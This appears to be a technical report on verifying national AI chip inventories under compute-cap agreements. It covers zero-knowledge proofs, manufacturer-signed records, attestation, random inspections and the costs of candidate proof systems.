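| 1, 2, 2, 3 | Passes | 260, 660, 122 |
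| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Fails | 260, 480, 180, 122 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | Passes | 382, 660 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Passes | 1,042 |

Under a limit of 500 million, no choice of labels passes both checks. Under 700 million, the first and third choices pass both. The third wrongly puts Sites 1 and 3 in one cluster, but the verifier has no reason to object.

This works because any two units in the same true cluster are, by definition, connected by a chain of qualifying links. The two ends of each link must have the same label, so all units in the cluster share one label, and the sum for that label includes the whole cluster. The sum may also include other units, but their totals can't be negative. If every label's sum is at most 700 million, every true cluster's total is therefore at most 700 million.

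The state never has to prove that two units are *not* connected, which would be much harder. Merging separate clusters can only raise a sum and bring the state closer to the limit. The exception is a rule that makes a large cluster an advantage, such as the one that allows new sites up to 10 percent larger than the largest existing one. Under such a rule, the state must also prove that the units under a label belong together. It can do this by choosing one unit as the centre of each cluster and naming, for every other unit, a linked neighbour one step closer to the centre.

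Network switches need their own rows as units with zero chips. Otherwise, two halls connected to the same switch would appear unlinked. Including switches also shortens the list of links, since 100 racks on one switch need 100 links instead of the 4,950 needed to list every pair of racks. To hide the number of links, the state can pad the list with links from a unit to itself, which always pass. Checking MIRI's memory threshold requires a second column with each unit's memory and a second sum per label. A cluster may stay off the register only if both sums are low enough.

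### Distance as a link

Co-location works in the same way if the parties say what it means in metres. Suppose any two units within 1,000 metres of each other count together. The state commits to each unit's coordinates, and the circuit treats a short distance as a qualifying link. It compares squares because it has no operation for a square root:

(1 − *d*) × (distance² − 1,000² − 1)

has to pass a range check. If hall 2b is 300 metres east and 400 metres north of hall 2a, the squared distance is 90,000 + 160,000 = 250,000. With *d* = 0 the result is −750,001, so *d* must be 1 and the halls must share a label.

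Latitude and longitude are awkward to use in a circuit, because a degree of longitude becomes shorter towards the poles. The parties can instead give each location as three coordinates, in metres from the centre of the Earth. The circuit then calculates the straight-line distance through the ground, which for two points 10 kilometres apart is only about a millimetre shorter than the distance along the surface.

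The circuit has to check every pair of sites, and 500 sites make 500 × 499 ÷ 2 = 124,750 pairs. Squared distances on Earth fit into 48 bits, so each pair takes about 55 constraints, and all the pairs together take about 6.9 million. That is less than a third the size of Perry and Zhukov's circuit for warhead records, which took 33 minutes to prove.

Labels also produce chains here, so a row of sites, each 900 metres from the next, would count as one cluster even if it stretched across the country. Parties that don't want this could instead limit the total around each site. For every site, the circuit adds its total to those of all other sites within 1,000 metres and compares the sum with the limit. This covers every group of sites that are all within 1,000 metres of one another, because the area around any member includes the whole group. The rule resembles the 2022 supercomputer definition,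 but with a radius instead of a volume, and owners can likewise avoid it by spreading out their hardware.

### Evidence for the coordinates

A zero-knowledge proof can easily show that committed coordinates lie in a given country or within a given distance of a point without revealing them, since this takes only a few range checks. But a state could commit to invented coordinates, so the proof also needs outside evidence that they are real.

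One possible way to locate chips is a method that Brass and Aarne proposed in 2024 and Rahman recommends for chip tracking. Servers at known locations, called landmarks, send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer after 0.2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 30 kilometres away. Whoever runs the landmark learns roughly where the chip is, so the method isn't zero-knowledge. To hide the location from the rival, a trusted operator could sign the measured radius together with the state's commitment, and the circuit would check that the committed coordinates lie within that radius of the landmark.

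Under a per-site limit, a state gains by claiming that its sites are far apart, so it has to prove a *minimum* distance between them. This proof requires two landmarks. If one unit is within 30 kilometres of one landmark, the other unit is within 30 kilometres of a second, and the landmarks are 100 kilometres apart, the units are at least 40 kilometres apart. The method is too coarse to separate two halls on one campus. The agreement can allow for this by counting any two units together unless the state proves that they are apart.

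Rahman notes that current chips lack this feature and that owners can't add it to chips without suitable firmware. Most coordinates would have to be obtained from inspectors or satellite images for years to come.

### Links that are not on the list

The distance check covers every pair of declared units because the circuit forms the pairs itself, but the state supplies the list of links and can leave some out. If the two halls of Site 2 were 2 kilometres apart and the state omitted the cable between them, it could label them separately and pass a limit of 500 million. No calculation on the list could detect the omission, because a state that had never laid the cable would truthfully submit the same list.

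A proof over committed links can show that the listed links respect the limit, but not that every link is listed. The agreement could require a row for every pair of units, with a bandwidth of zero where no link exists. To hide a link, the state would then have to commit to a false zero, which an inspector who found the cable could expose by asking the state to open that row. Monitoring equipment doesn't remove the problem either. In the protocol that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, the verifier depends on the owner's attestation that the monitoring software covers all links between nodes.

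## Tying the committed inventory to real chips

A commitment prevents a state from changing its figures later, but the state can still commit to false ones, so the verifier has to compare at least part of the inventory with the hardware. Unlisted cables, covered in the previous section, pose the same problem, but chips are easier to trace because manufacturers give them serial numbers.

The state in the running example declares 77,000 chips with a weighted total of 1,042 million. Suppose it secretly has another 5,000 type-C chips at Site 2. Its true total is then 1,222 million, above the cap of 1,200 million, and Site 2 has 840 million, above the site limit of 700 million. The state could hide these chips in several ways:

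| What the state does with the 5,000 chips | What this hides | Main check | What the check reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits them | Both breaches | Comparing deliveries with the inventory, and inspecting the site | Whether the numbers balance, and what the inspected site contains |
| Enters them as type A | Both breaches (the declared total is 1,067 million, with 685 million at Site 2) | The manufacturer's signature on each chip's type | Only that the types are right, if a circuit checks the signatures |
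| Gives them the serial numbers of declared chips | Both breaches | Identity keys, and inspecting both chips at the same time | The identity of the inspected chips |
| Enters them at Site 1 | The breach at Site 2 | Opening the entry for Site 2 and counting the chips there | The site's location, chip types and counts |
| Moves them away before an inspection | Whatever the inspectors would have found | Short notice, and dated records of every movement | The movements whose records the state opens |

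### Manufacturers' signed records

A manufacturer could digitally sign a record of each batch it ships, listing the chips' serial numbers and type, the buyer and the date. The state uses this record as a private input to its proof. The circuit checks that the signature is valid and that the type in the inventory matches the signed one, without revealing the type or the manufacturer to the verifier. Signing batches instead of single chips reduces the number of signatures the circuit has to check, and each check takes a lot of computation.

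The state then cannot enter type-C chips as type A unless it has spare type-A records, for example from chips it has scrapped. But it can still omit a chip's record. To catch this, the verifier also needs to know that the state has accounted for every delivery.

Pedersen commitments suit this task. Suppose manufacturers have delivered 7,400 type-C chips to the state and publish a commitment to that number. The state publishes separate commitments to its counts of scrapped chips (250), resold chips (150) and chips in its inventory (7,000). The verifier divides the manufacturers' commitment by the other three. If the numbers balance, the result is a commitment to zero, and the state can prove this by revealing the combined random number. The verifier learns none of the four counts. If the state left 2,000 chips out of its inventory, it would have to claim 2,250 scrapped chips instead of 250,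 so the agreement should require evidence of destruction, for example by having an inspector watch the state crush the chips.

The calculation works only if the delivery records name the real owner. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and other distributors, so its own records may name only a middleman. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes tracking each chip from the factory through packaging to its final owner, in a directory that an international consortium would maintain. If a chip disappeared on the way, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Shavit considers this feasible because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips of the required class in 2023.

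Such tracking does not cover chips that manufacturers sold before it began, and buyers deliberately leave smuggled chips out of their records. Trust in a manufacturer's records also depends on its nationality. The United States could reasonably trust Nvidia's records of sales to China, but China would have less reason to trust Nvidia's records of sales to the US government. The positions are reversed for Huawei's chips.

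### Identity keys and remote attestation

A serial number is easy to copy, but a private key inside a chip is much harder to extract. In remote attestation, the verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signature on that number and a hash of its firmware. A certificate from the manufacturer links the key to a particular chip.

Nvidia builds such keys into the H100 and its successors as part of Confidential Computing, so that cloud customers can check which chip and firmware they are using. The older A100 does not support this. Shavit reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to build Caliptra, an open-source security module, into their chips. Baker and colleagues write that some on-chip security features are already common, but that states may have to replace chips that lack secure versions of them.

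*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. These include counting a chip's operations, proving how a developer trained a model, and enforcing limits in hardware. An inventory proof needs only a reliable identity for each chip, not any of these three mechanisms, so it could probably be introduced earlier than rules on how parties use their chips.

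The chips' identities can also stay hidden from the verifier. On the declaration date, the verifier publishes one random number and every declared chip signs it. The state then proves in zero knowledge that each row of its inventory has a valid signature from a different certified key. This shows that the declared chips exist, which helps with ratios and share limits but not with a cap, because a chip that the state wants to hide can stay switched off or disconnected and never sign.

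Attestation is also weak evidence of location, since a server at Site 1 can forward the random number to a chip at Site 2. An inspector on site can prevent this by connecting a device directly to the server. Shavit adds that a well-equipped owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice, so inspectors still need to examine the chips in person.

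### One serial number, one chip

A circuit can rule out duplicate serial numbers the same way it rules out duplicate sites, by requiring the inventory's serial numbers to be in strictly increasing order. Under a cap, a duplicate row only raises the state's total, so this check matters mainly for ratios and shares.

Under a cap, the danger is that two physical chips share the same number. If the state relabels its 5,000 hidden chips with the numbers of declared type-C chips, an inspector who looks up any of them will find a matching row. Identity keys expose the copy unless the state has also extracted the original chip's key. Without keys, inspectors must either see both chips at once or put a seal on each chip they check.

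Two companies could also both count the same chip, for example to inflate the domestic side of the 50 percent test. To detect this, they could compare their lists using private set intersection, which reveals only the entries on both lists.

### Opening random entries

If 5 percent of the entries in a long inventory are false, 20 random openings have a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of missing all of them, and so a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. Raising that to 95 percent takes 59 openings, or 299 if only 1 percent of entries are false. A short list needs fewer because inspectors never open the same entry twice. With five false entries in a list of 100, 45 openings give a 95 percent chance of finding one.

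The state must commit to its inventory before anyone chooses the entries to check, and neither side should control the choice. Each side can commit to a random number, and then both can open their commitments and use the sum to select the entries.

It would be a mistake here to select chips in proportion to their declared rating, as financial auditors often select entries in proportion to their value. In the table, the 5,000 type-C chips that the state entered as type A are 6.1 percent of its 82,000 chips but only 2.3 percent of its declared weighted total. If every chip has the same chance of selection, 48 openings have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of these 5,000 chips. If the chance of selection is proportional to the declared rating, the same probability requires 127 openings.

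The inspector then has to find the selected chip. In Shavit's scheme, the inspector looks for signs of tampering and compares the chip's serial number with the requested one. A match also shows that the owner has not resold the chip. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres can remove storage and other sensitive parts and bring the chips to a neutral place. Inspecting a chip there hides which site it came from, provided the site number in the opened row stays closed.

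Even so, the sample reveals roughly what the state owns. A sample of 59 chips from the honest inventory of 77,000 would include about five of type C, from which the verifier could estimate that type C makes up 3 to 19 percent of the stock. Opening whole site entries reveals much more. If a state with 100 sites opens 20 random entries every half-year, inspectors will have seen about 59 of them after two years.

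Random openings cannot find a site that the state never entered in the inventory, because the inspectors draw only from its entries. They can partly correct for this by choosing chips from the racks and asking the state to open the matching rows, but only at sites they are already visiting. If 5 percent of the chips in a hall are missing from the inventory, 59 random choices again find at least one of them with a probability of 95 percent.

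### The nuclear escrow

The escrow that Philippe and colleagues designed for North Korea addresses undeclared sites by giving every grid point in the country a leaf in its Merkle tree, including the empty ones. North Korea would publish the root at the start of the talks, possibly before negotiations, and open the leaves over several years. Philippe and colleagues expected the country to have 100 to 200 sites to declare.

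Each leaf has two layers. The outer layer contains the facility's type, coordinates and status, a random number from the inspectors, and a hash of the inner layer. The random number shows that North Korea did not prepare the commitment in advance. The inner layer contains the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer layer first and the inner one just before an inspection. A chip declaration could use the same structure, with the site's location and weighted total in the outer layer and the counts by type in the inner one.

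Philippe and colleagues note that selecting sites at random would give the United States more confidence, but North Korea might prefer to choose the order and begin with sites that are already known. The scheme allows either, so inspections can proceed at the pace of the negotiations.

If the United States asked about a suspected site and the opened leaf listed it, both sides could wait for a scheduled inspection. An empty leaf would show only that North Korea had not declared a site there, so a special inspection would have to establish that no forbidden activity was taking place. North Korea could not add the site after hearing the question, which would give it a reason to declare everything at the start. The strength of that incentive depends on how likely the United States is to ask about the right place.

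The scheme also assumes that North Korea stops moving its weapons between sites, which satellites could help to check. AI companies replace and move chips constantly, and satellites can't distinguish a lorry full of servers from any other lorry. The warhead passports that Perry and Zhukov built are a better model, because the owner commits to every movement when it happens. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, but the other side cannot tell which records belong to the same warhead until it requests an opening. It then sees only the fields it asked for.

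The rules also allow for accidents. In one example, Russia has 72 to 80 hours to move a warhead by rail, but a blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia cannot prove that the journey met the rule, so it marks the record as an exception and opens the explanation. The United States can then accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission. Chip owners would need a similar procedure for emergency repairs.

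Perry and Zhukov assume that the national warhead databases are accurate. They argue that a state with a false second database would risk losing track of its weapons, and that foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancies. The argument is weaker for chips because, although companies need accurate records for their accounts, insurance and warranties, a missing accelerator is not a security emergency.

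### How customers check an exchange

Cryptocurrency exchanges hold coins for their customers. After Mt. Gox, once the largest exchange, lost most of its customers' funds, others came under pressure to prove that they could pay what they owed. Princeton CITP's *Provisions*, a blog post by one of the designers of such a proof, describes a method based on Merkle trees that Greg Maxwell proposed in 2013. The method revealed an exchange's total assets and blockchain addresses, which exchanges gave as a reason for continuing to rely on auditors.

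*Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) removed these disclosures. The exchange takes a long list of public blockchain addresses and proves that it has the private keys to some of them, without revealing which. This gives a commitment to its total assets. For its liabilities, the exchange publishes a commitment to each customer's balance and privately gives each customer the random number used in theirs, so that they can check that the commitment is included and contains the right amount. Anyone can multiply these commitments to get a commitment to the total. The exchange then proves that its assets are at least as large as its liabilities. Dagher and colleagues report practical computing times for an exchange with millions of customers and describe an extension that stops exchanges from using the same coins to cover each other's losses.

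Under a cap, chips resemble the exchange's liabilities, because the party making the claim wants the total to look small. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard for the liability side alone, called DAPOL. The paper restricts DAPOL to cases where the audited party has no incentive to overstate its obligations, and a state under a cap has no incentive to overstate its chips. The paper also suggests uses outside finance, such as letting users of a social network check that the network has counted their reports of offensive content.

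DAPOL+, a later version, combines a Merkle tree with Pedersen commitments, so that each node also commits to the sum of the leaves below it. For the three sites and one empty leaf, the bottom row has 260, 660, 122 and 0 million, the next row has 920 and 122 million, and the root has 1,042 million. To check Site 2, an inspector receives its opened total of 660 million and closed commitments to 260 and 122 million. The inspector multiplies the three commitments and checks that the product matches the root commitment, which the state also uses to prove the cap. As with chip counts, the closed commitments need range proofs to rule out negative subtotals.

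The nuclear escrow's map could include the same sums. An inspector who opened the leaf for a location would learn whether the state had declared a site there and, if so, whether the site's chips were counted in the total that passed the cap. With 151,200 grid points, each such check takes 18 hashes and 18 closed subtotals.

### Who could play the customer's part

With these proofs, customers can catch an exchange that leaves them out, because they know their own balances and lose money if they are omitted. Only a few of them have to check. If an exchange omits 50 customers and each has a 10 percent chance of checking, there is a 99.5 percent chance that at least one notices. But an exchange that can see who checks can omit customers who never do.

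For chips, nobody has both the knowledge and the incentive:

- Manufacturers know what they sold. They could check that each delivery is in the inventory, but they gain little by accusing a large buyer, and a state can put pressure on its own manufacturers.
- Cloud customers can ask a rented chip for its identity and check whether the inventory includes it. They lose nothing if it doesn't, and a secret government site has no outside customers.
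- Lenders and insurers have records of the chips they finance or insure, and a reason to verify that these chips exist. They have no particular interest in whether the state declared them.
- Employees know about the chips they work with. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which need little new technology, but they call the effectiveness of both unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a violation has and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether the accomplices can lie undetected.
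- The rival state has the strongest incentive, since it is the one that an omission harms. It has to find the chips first.

The most promising approach is probably to have manufacturers on the rival's side check their own deliveries while the rival's intelligence services look for the remaining chips. The state should automatically give every manufacturer the proofs for all of that manufacturer's deliveries, because if it waited for requests, it could omit only the chips that nobody checks.

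### How much capacity could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how large a hidden site could be. They cite a catalogue by Epoch AI that locates about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources, so this figure is not a detection rate. Epoch AI also estimates who owns the chips. It assigns 15.7 million to particular companies and 1.12 million to China as a whole, which leaves 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, and that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

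Epoch AI derives its ownership estimates mainly from company revenues, analysts' estimates and public statements, not from a count of chips. It does not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China.

Analysts find large sites in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and typically has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which are unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites, since millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as such a container.

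Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. This threshold depends on one study of an image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence services may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

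In the running example, the honest state has 158 million TPP left under its cap, which is about 9,975 H100s. A single hidden site at the detection threshold would put the state over its cap. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would add 1,584 million TPP, more than the entire cap. For a party with a cap of 2 million H100-equivalents, the same two sites would be 0.5 and 5 percent of the cap. Uncertainty about hidden sites therefore matters much more for small caps.

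The threshold also applies to each site separately. Ten hidden sites of 9,000 H100-equivalents each would all be below it but would total 90,000. The parties could leave a margin for hidden sites by setting the cap below the capacity they are willing to tolerate, but several sites of this size could exceed any reasonable margin.

Hidden capacity should matter less over time if manufacturers' records cover all new chips. The state could then hide only chips it acquired before the agreement, and these would gradually fall behind new models. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if new chips are fully tracked, the search for hidden sites is needed only when the agreement begins.

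### How much inspectors still have to do

On one view, verification has to rely mostly on physical inspection, because every cryptographic check depends on someone inspecting the hardware. Shavit's scheme needs inspectors to catch tampering that attestation cannot detect. Ansari argues that hardware for such agreements should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do, and evidence of tampering is useful only if someone examines the chip.

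A committed inventory lets inspectors learn more from fewer checks, because they can sample chips from it at random. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, checking all 77,000 chips would take 77 inspectors a full year, while checking a random sample of 59 would take one inspector about three weeks. A plain list would allow the same sampling, but a commitment also lets the state keep the rest of the list secret.

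An early commitment also makes a discrepancy harder to explain away. If the state declared each site's figures just before the inspection, it could adjust them to match what the inspectors would see. Once the state has committed to the figures, it can no longer edit them, so an unlisted chip in the hall contradicts its declaration. Philippe and colleagues expect confidence in the unopened part to grow with each successful inspection. That is reasonable if the inspected entries are chosen at random, but much less so if the state picks the sites.

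The reply is strongest for mislabelled and misplaced chips at declared sites, and weakest for undeclared sites. To check for those, inspectors need the right to visit unlisted places, and each visit may expose a facility that has nothing to do with AI chips. According to an article in War on the Rocks, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the two governments disagreed about how much of that uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

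## Choosing a proof system, estimating its cost and accepting a proof

Two states would exchange only a few inventory proofs a year, so proof size and checking time matter little. The parties should care more about how easily they can change the rule, whom they must trust, and how long the proofs stay secure.

### The candidates

Range proofs on commitments, such as Bulletproofs, are the lightest option. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* reports a proof size of about 640 bytes for twelve 16-bit ranges. Its system uses Bulletproofs partly because the permitted bounds can change without repeating a trusted setup. A cap is just as easy to change, because the verifier only has to use the new limit or rating in its own calculation. Rules with hidden types or interdependent conditions need a circuit instead.

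Groth16 and PLONK prove circuits with pairings, operations on elliptic curves that let the verifier check products of hidden values. In tests of *ShadowPath* (2026), a system for checking whether a digital credential is still valid, proving the same circuit took 2.1 seconds with Groth16 and 25.6 seconds with PLONK. But PLONK, unlike Groth16, does not need a new trusted setup when the rule changes.

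Two rival states can run a trusted setup safely if each contributes a random number and then deletes it. A forger would need both numbers, so neither state has to rely on the other to delete its number.

Hash-based proofs, or STARKs, need no such setup but are longer (Nainwal, Kamble and Awathare, 2025, *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs*). *Benchmarks Report* (2026) compares 15 proof systems on one computer with 8 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. In its tests, a Groth16 proof took about 1 kilobyte. Among the hash-based systems, a proof that one digital signature is valid took 64 kilobytes with Miden and 12.2 megabytes with Ligetron. Seven of the 15 systems do not hide the data. Six offer only 96 to 100 bits of security. The usual level is 128 bits, which means a forger needs about 2^128 attempts. Only ProveKit and Ligetron hide the data, offer 128-bit security and resist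 quantum computers.

Virtual machines such as RISC Zero and SP1 prove that an ordinary program ran correctly. *zk-X509* (2026) checks conventional identity certificates in SP1 using programs written in Rust, a common programming language. The parties could write a limit as a page of ordinary code and edit the code to change the limit. This convenience adds computing time. In *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025), proving times for 58 test programs ranged from 0.5 to 2,071 seconds with RISC Zero and from 0.4 to 206 seconds with SP1.

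Newer versions of SP1 are faster. *PP-Mark* (2026), a method for watermarking AI-generated content, needed 48.6 seconds per proof with version 5 and a projected 17 seconds with version 6.3.1. The proof shrank from 40.7 to 2.8 megabytes. PP-Mark's developers had also changed their own code, so the new version of SP1 may not explain all of the gain. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* claims that SP1 can prove 99.7 percent of sampled Ethereum blocks in under 12 seconds each, but Succinct develops SP1 and made these measurements itself.

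The figures below come from different programs and machines, so only large differences mean anything:

| Method | Proof size | Proving time | Checking time | To change the rule | Trusted setup | Can a quantum computer forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 0.6–1.1 kB | 6 ms for one range | 1 ms | Use new numbers | None | Yes |
| Groth16 | 0.2–1 kB | 2.1 s | 8 ms | Repeat the setup | One per circuit | Yes |
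| PLONK | 0.5–1.4 kB | 25.6 s | 10–25 ms | Derive a new key | One for all circuits | Yes |
| ProveKit (hash-based) | 388–614 kB | 2.4 s for one signature | Not given | Derive a new key | None | No known method |
| RISC Zero, SP1 | 218 kB (RISC Zero), 2.8 MB (SP1) | 0.4 s to 35 min | 13–730 ms (RISC Zero) | Edit the program | None | No known method |

SP1 can also wrap its proof in a Groth16 or PLONK proof, which is much shorter but again requires the setup and is vulnerable to quantum computers. The parties would have to confirm that the kind of proof they choose hides the inventory, since proofs from virtual machines do not always hide it.

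A quantum computer could forge new proofs of the first three kinds, but it could not extract the inventory from old ones. A proof that the verifier accepted and recorded in 2027 would stay convincing, because nobody could have forged it at the time. An agreement could therefore begin with elliptic curves and replace them later. But reports in late 2026 of a faster attack on elliptic curves using ordinary computers are a reason to begin with hashes instead.

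Kadianakis (2025), writing for the Ethereum Foundation in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, says that many hash-based proof systems rely on unproven mathematical conjectures. Researchers disproved some of these in 2025, so a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would make forgery about a million times easier. The foundation set a target of 128 provable bits by the end of 2026, with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes. More security usually means longer proofs, and Ethereum needs short ones because its computers send them to each other over a network. Two states could choose much more cautious settings and accept a proof of several megabytes.

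For a single cap, range proofs remain the simplest choice. For a full table of sites, a hash-based circuit that hides its data, such as ProveKit's, probably fits best. A virtual machine would be most useful during the negotiations, while the rule is still changing.

### The cost of a table of sites

Suppose a state has 500 sites and the rating table lists 20 chip types, which makes 10,000 counts. Checking that a count fits into 32 binary digits takes 33 constraints. Committing to the count takes one hash, and *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship* gives a figure of about 250 constraints for Poseidon, a circuit-friendly hash. A reasonable allowance is 330 constraints per count, which leaves some room for ratings, sums and limits. The whole table then needs about 3.3 million constraints.

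Published proving speeds differ enormously. Consensys, which develops the proof software gnark, claims over 2 million constraints per second for Groth16 on a circuit with 8 million constraints. Perry and Zhukov's warhead prototype managed about 11,600 per second. At these two speeds, three versions of the inventory circuit would take:

| Circuit | Constraints | At 2 million per second | At 11,600 per second |
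|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 counts, with Poseidon | 3.3 million | 1.7 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 10,000 counts, with SHA-256 | 50 million | 25 seconds | 72 minutes |
| 2 million chips, one row each, without signatures | 660 million | 5.5 minutes | 16 hours |

PLONK took twelve times as long as Groth16 in the *ShadowPath* tests. If the same ratio held here, the Poseidon version would still finish within an hour at the slower speed.

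SHA-256, the American standard hash, takes about 25,000 constraints for each block of data. The estimate assumes the state packs all 20 counts of a site into one leaf of its Merkle tree, so the whole tree needs only about 2,000 blocks. Poseidon is much newer, so a cautious government may prefer a hash it already uses elsewhere, and this table is small enough to make that practical.

Memory may be a tighter limit than time. *Zero-knowledge proofs for Aptos Keyless* gives a rule of thumb that a Groth16 prover's key file takes about 160 bytes per constraint. That is 530 megabytes for the Poseidon table but 106 gigabytes for the list of 2 million chips. In *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU*, Carolino, Nussbaum and colleagues (2026) ran PLONK on graphics processors with 16 and 24 gigabytes of memory, and proving time rose steeply once the circuit filled that memory. The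 state can stay within memory by splitting a long list into, say, 100 parts. Each part's proof covers a commitment to a hidden subtotal, and the verifier combines the subtotals to check the cap.

### One signature per chip

An inventory that lists every serial number also needs evidence that a manufacturer vouches for each chip. Conventional signatures take a lot of computation to check inside a circuit. Checking a signature in ECDSA, a widely used scheme, takes hundreds of elliptic-curve operations, usually modulo a different prime from the circuit's own. When the primes differ, the circuit has to build every multiplication from smaller operations.

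*Benchmarks Report* gives times for one ECDSA signature on its small computer. For signatures that resist quantum computers, remix7531 (2026), in *Benchmarking SLH-DSA STARK Aggregation*, measured RISC Zero on a fast gaming graphics card. The last two columns multiply these times by the number of signatures:

| System and signature | One signature | One per chip (2 million) | One per shipment of 1,000 chips (2,000) |
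|---|---|---|---|
| Miden, ECDSA | 0.35 s | 8 days | 12 minutes |
| Barretenberg, ECDSA | 1.14 s | 26 days | 38 minutes |
| ProveKit, ECDSA | 2.35 s | 54 days | 78 minutes |
| RISC Zero, SLH-DSA | 4.1 s | 95 days | 2.3 hours |

A large proof would do some fixed work only once, so the totals are probably too high. Signatures would still take most of the time, because a chip's row without its signature takes only 28 milliseconds even at Perry and Zhukov's speed. Miden leads because it has a built-in component for elliptic curves. It resists quantum computers but is not one of the two systems with all three security properties, so it must lack either secrecy or full 128-bit security.

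Signing whole shipments avoids most of this computation. The manufacturer puts a shipment's serial numbers into a Merkle tree and signs the root. If the state still owns the whole shipment, the circuit can rebuild the tree with about one Poseidon hash per chip, which adds 500 million constraints for 2 million chips. If the state has resold some chips from a shipment of 1,000, the circuit needs up to ten hashes for each remaining chip.

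Manufacturers could even take the signatures out of the circuit. A manufacturer would put its shipments to all customers in one larger tree and sign only the root, and the verifier would check this signature openly. The circuit would then have to show that each of the state's 2,000 shipments is in the tree, without revealing which shipments they are. If the tree holds a million shipments, this takes 20 hashes for each of the 2,000, or about 10 million constraints in total.

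### Accepting a proof

The verifier's procedure has six steps:

1. **Rebuild the circuit.** Each side compiles the agreed source code on its own computers and compares the resulting verification key with the one on file. RISC Zero identifies a program by a value called the ImageId, according to *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025). If the rebuilt program has a different ImageId, the prover ran something else.
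2. **Check the statement.** The verifier compares the hash of the rating table, the closing date, the cap and the site limit with its own copy of the agreement.
3. **Check the commitment.** It must be the one that the state deposited for this date.
4. **Run test inventories that must fail.**
5. **Verify the proof.** This takes from a few milliseconds to a few seconds, so the verifier can repeat it with independently written software.
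6. **Record the result.** The verifier keeps the proof, the statement, the key, the software version and a dated receipt, so that others can repeat the check.

The verifier can skip the test inventories when neither the source code nor the software has changed since the last declaration. For the state with three sites, a cap of 1,200 million and a site limit of 700 million, the tests could be:

| Test | Change to the honest inventory | Reason to reject it |
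|---|---|---|
| Just over the cap | Add 31,597 type-A chips and one type-B chip at Site 1 | The total is 1,200,001,000 |
| Negative count | Add a record of −1 type-C chips at Site 3 | Counts cannot be negative |
| Split site | Add 5,000 type-B chips at Site 2 and list the site twice, with 560 and 180 million | Site 2 really has 740 million |
| Unlisted type | Add one chip of "type 4" with a rating of 5,000 | The rating table has no such entry |

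Each inventory breaks only one rule, so if the circuit accepts it, the tester can see which check is missing. All ratings in the example are multiples of 1,000, so the smallest possible excess over the cap is 1,000. If the agreement has a default entry for unlisted chips, the circuit should still reject "type 4" but accept the same chip when it is listed under the default. The tests also need an inventory that must pass, because a broken circuit might reject everything. Adding 31,600 type-A chips at Site 1 brings the total to exactly 1,200 million, which an "at most" limit of that amount allows.

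The testers have to fill in the circuit's private values for these inventories directly, rather than rely on error messages from the state's proving program. That program may refuse an inventory that the circuit would accept, and a cheat would rewrite the program. For the split site, the testers should try the false digit that restarts the running sum halfway through Site 2.

Tests can't rule out every gap in a circuit, but some tools can prove mathematically that it enforces what its designers intended. zkSecurity has tried several. Its reviewer reproduced public examples for one tool, ACL2, in three hours but could not find the source code for one published application. Two governments would need all of the code and proofs to be public.

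### When a proof fails or does not arrive

If the final check fails, the verifier knows only that the proof does not match the statement. The file may have been corrupted in transmission, the two sides may have used different versions of the table or the software, or the state may have tried to cheat. A failed check does not show that the state is over its cap. A state over its cap would probably send nothing, since it could not produce a valid proof, but a proof can also be missing because of a computer failure, a new chip without a rating, or a political dispute.

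Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, describes the same problem for records of AI workloads in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The checks stop deterring anyone if a cheater can pass off every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms, and having the parties agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

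For an inventory, this series could be short. The verifier repeats the check on another machine. If it fails again, the state has perhaps two weeks to send a new proof for the same commitment. If that proof also fails, a neutral inspectorate opens the commitment and adds up the figures. The state must not replace the commitment during this process, or it could change its figures while claiming to repair the proof. If the figures themselves contain an honest mistake, the state should explain the correction to the inspectorate and leave the original on file.

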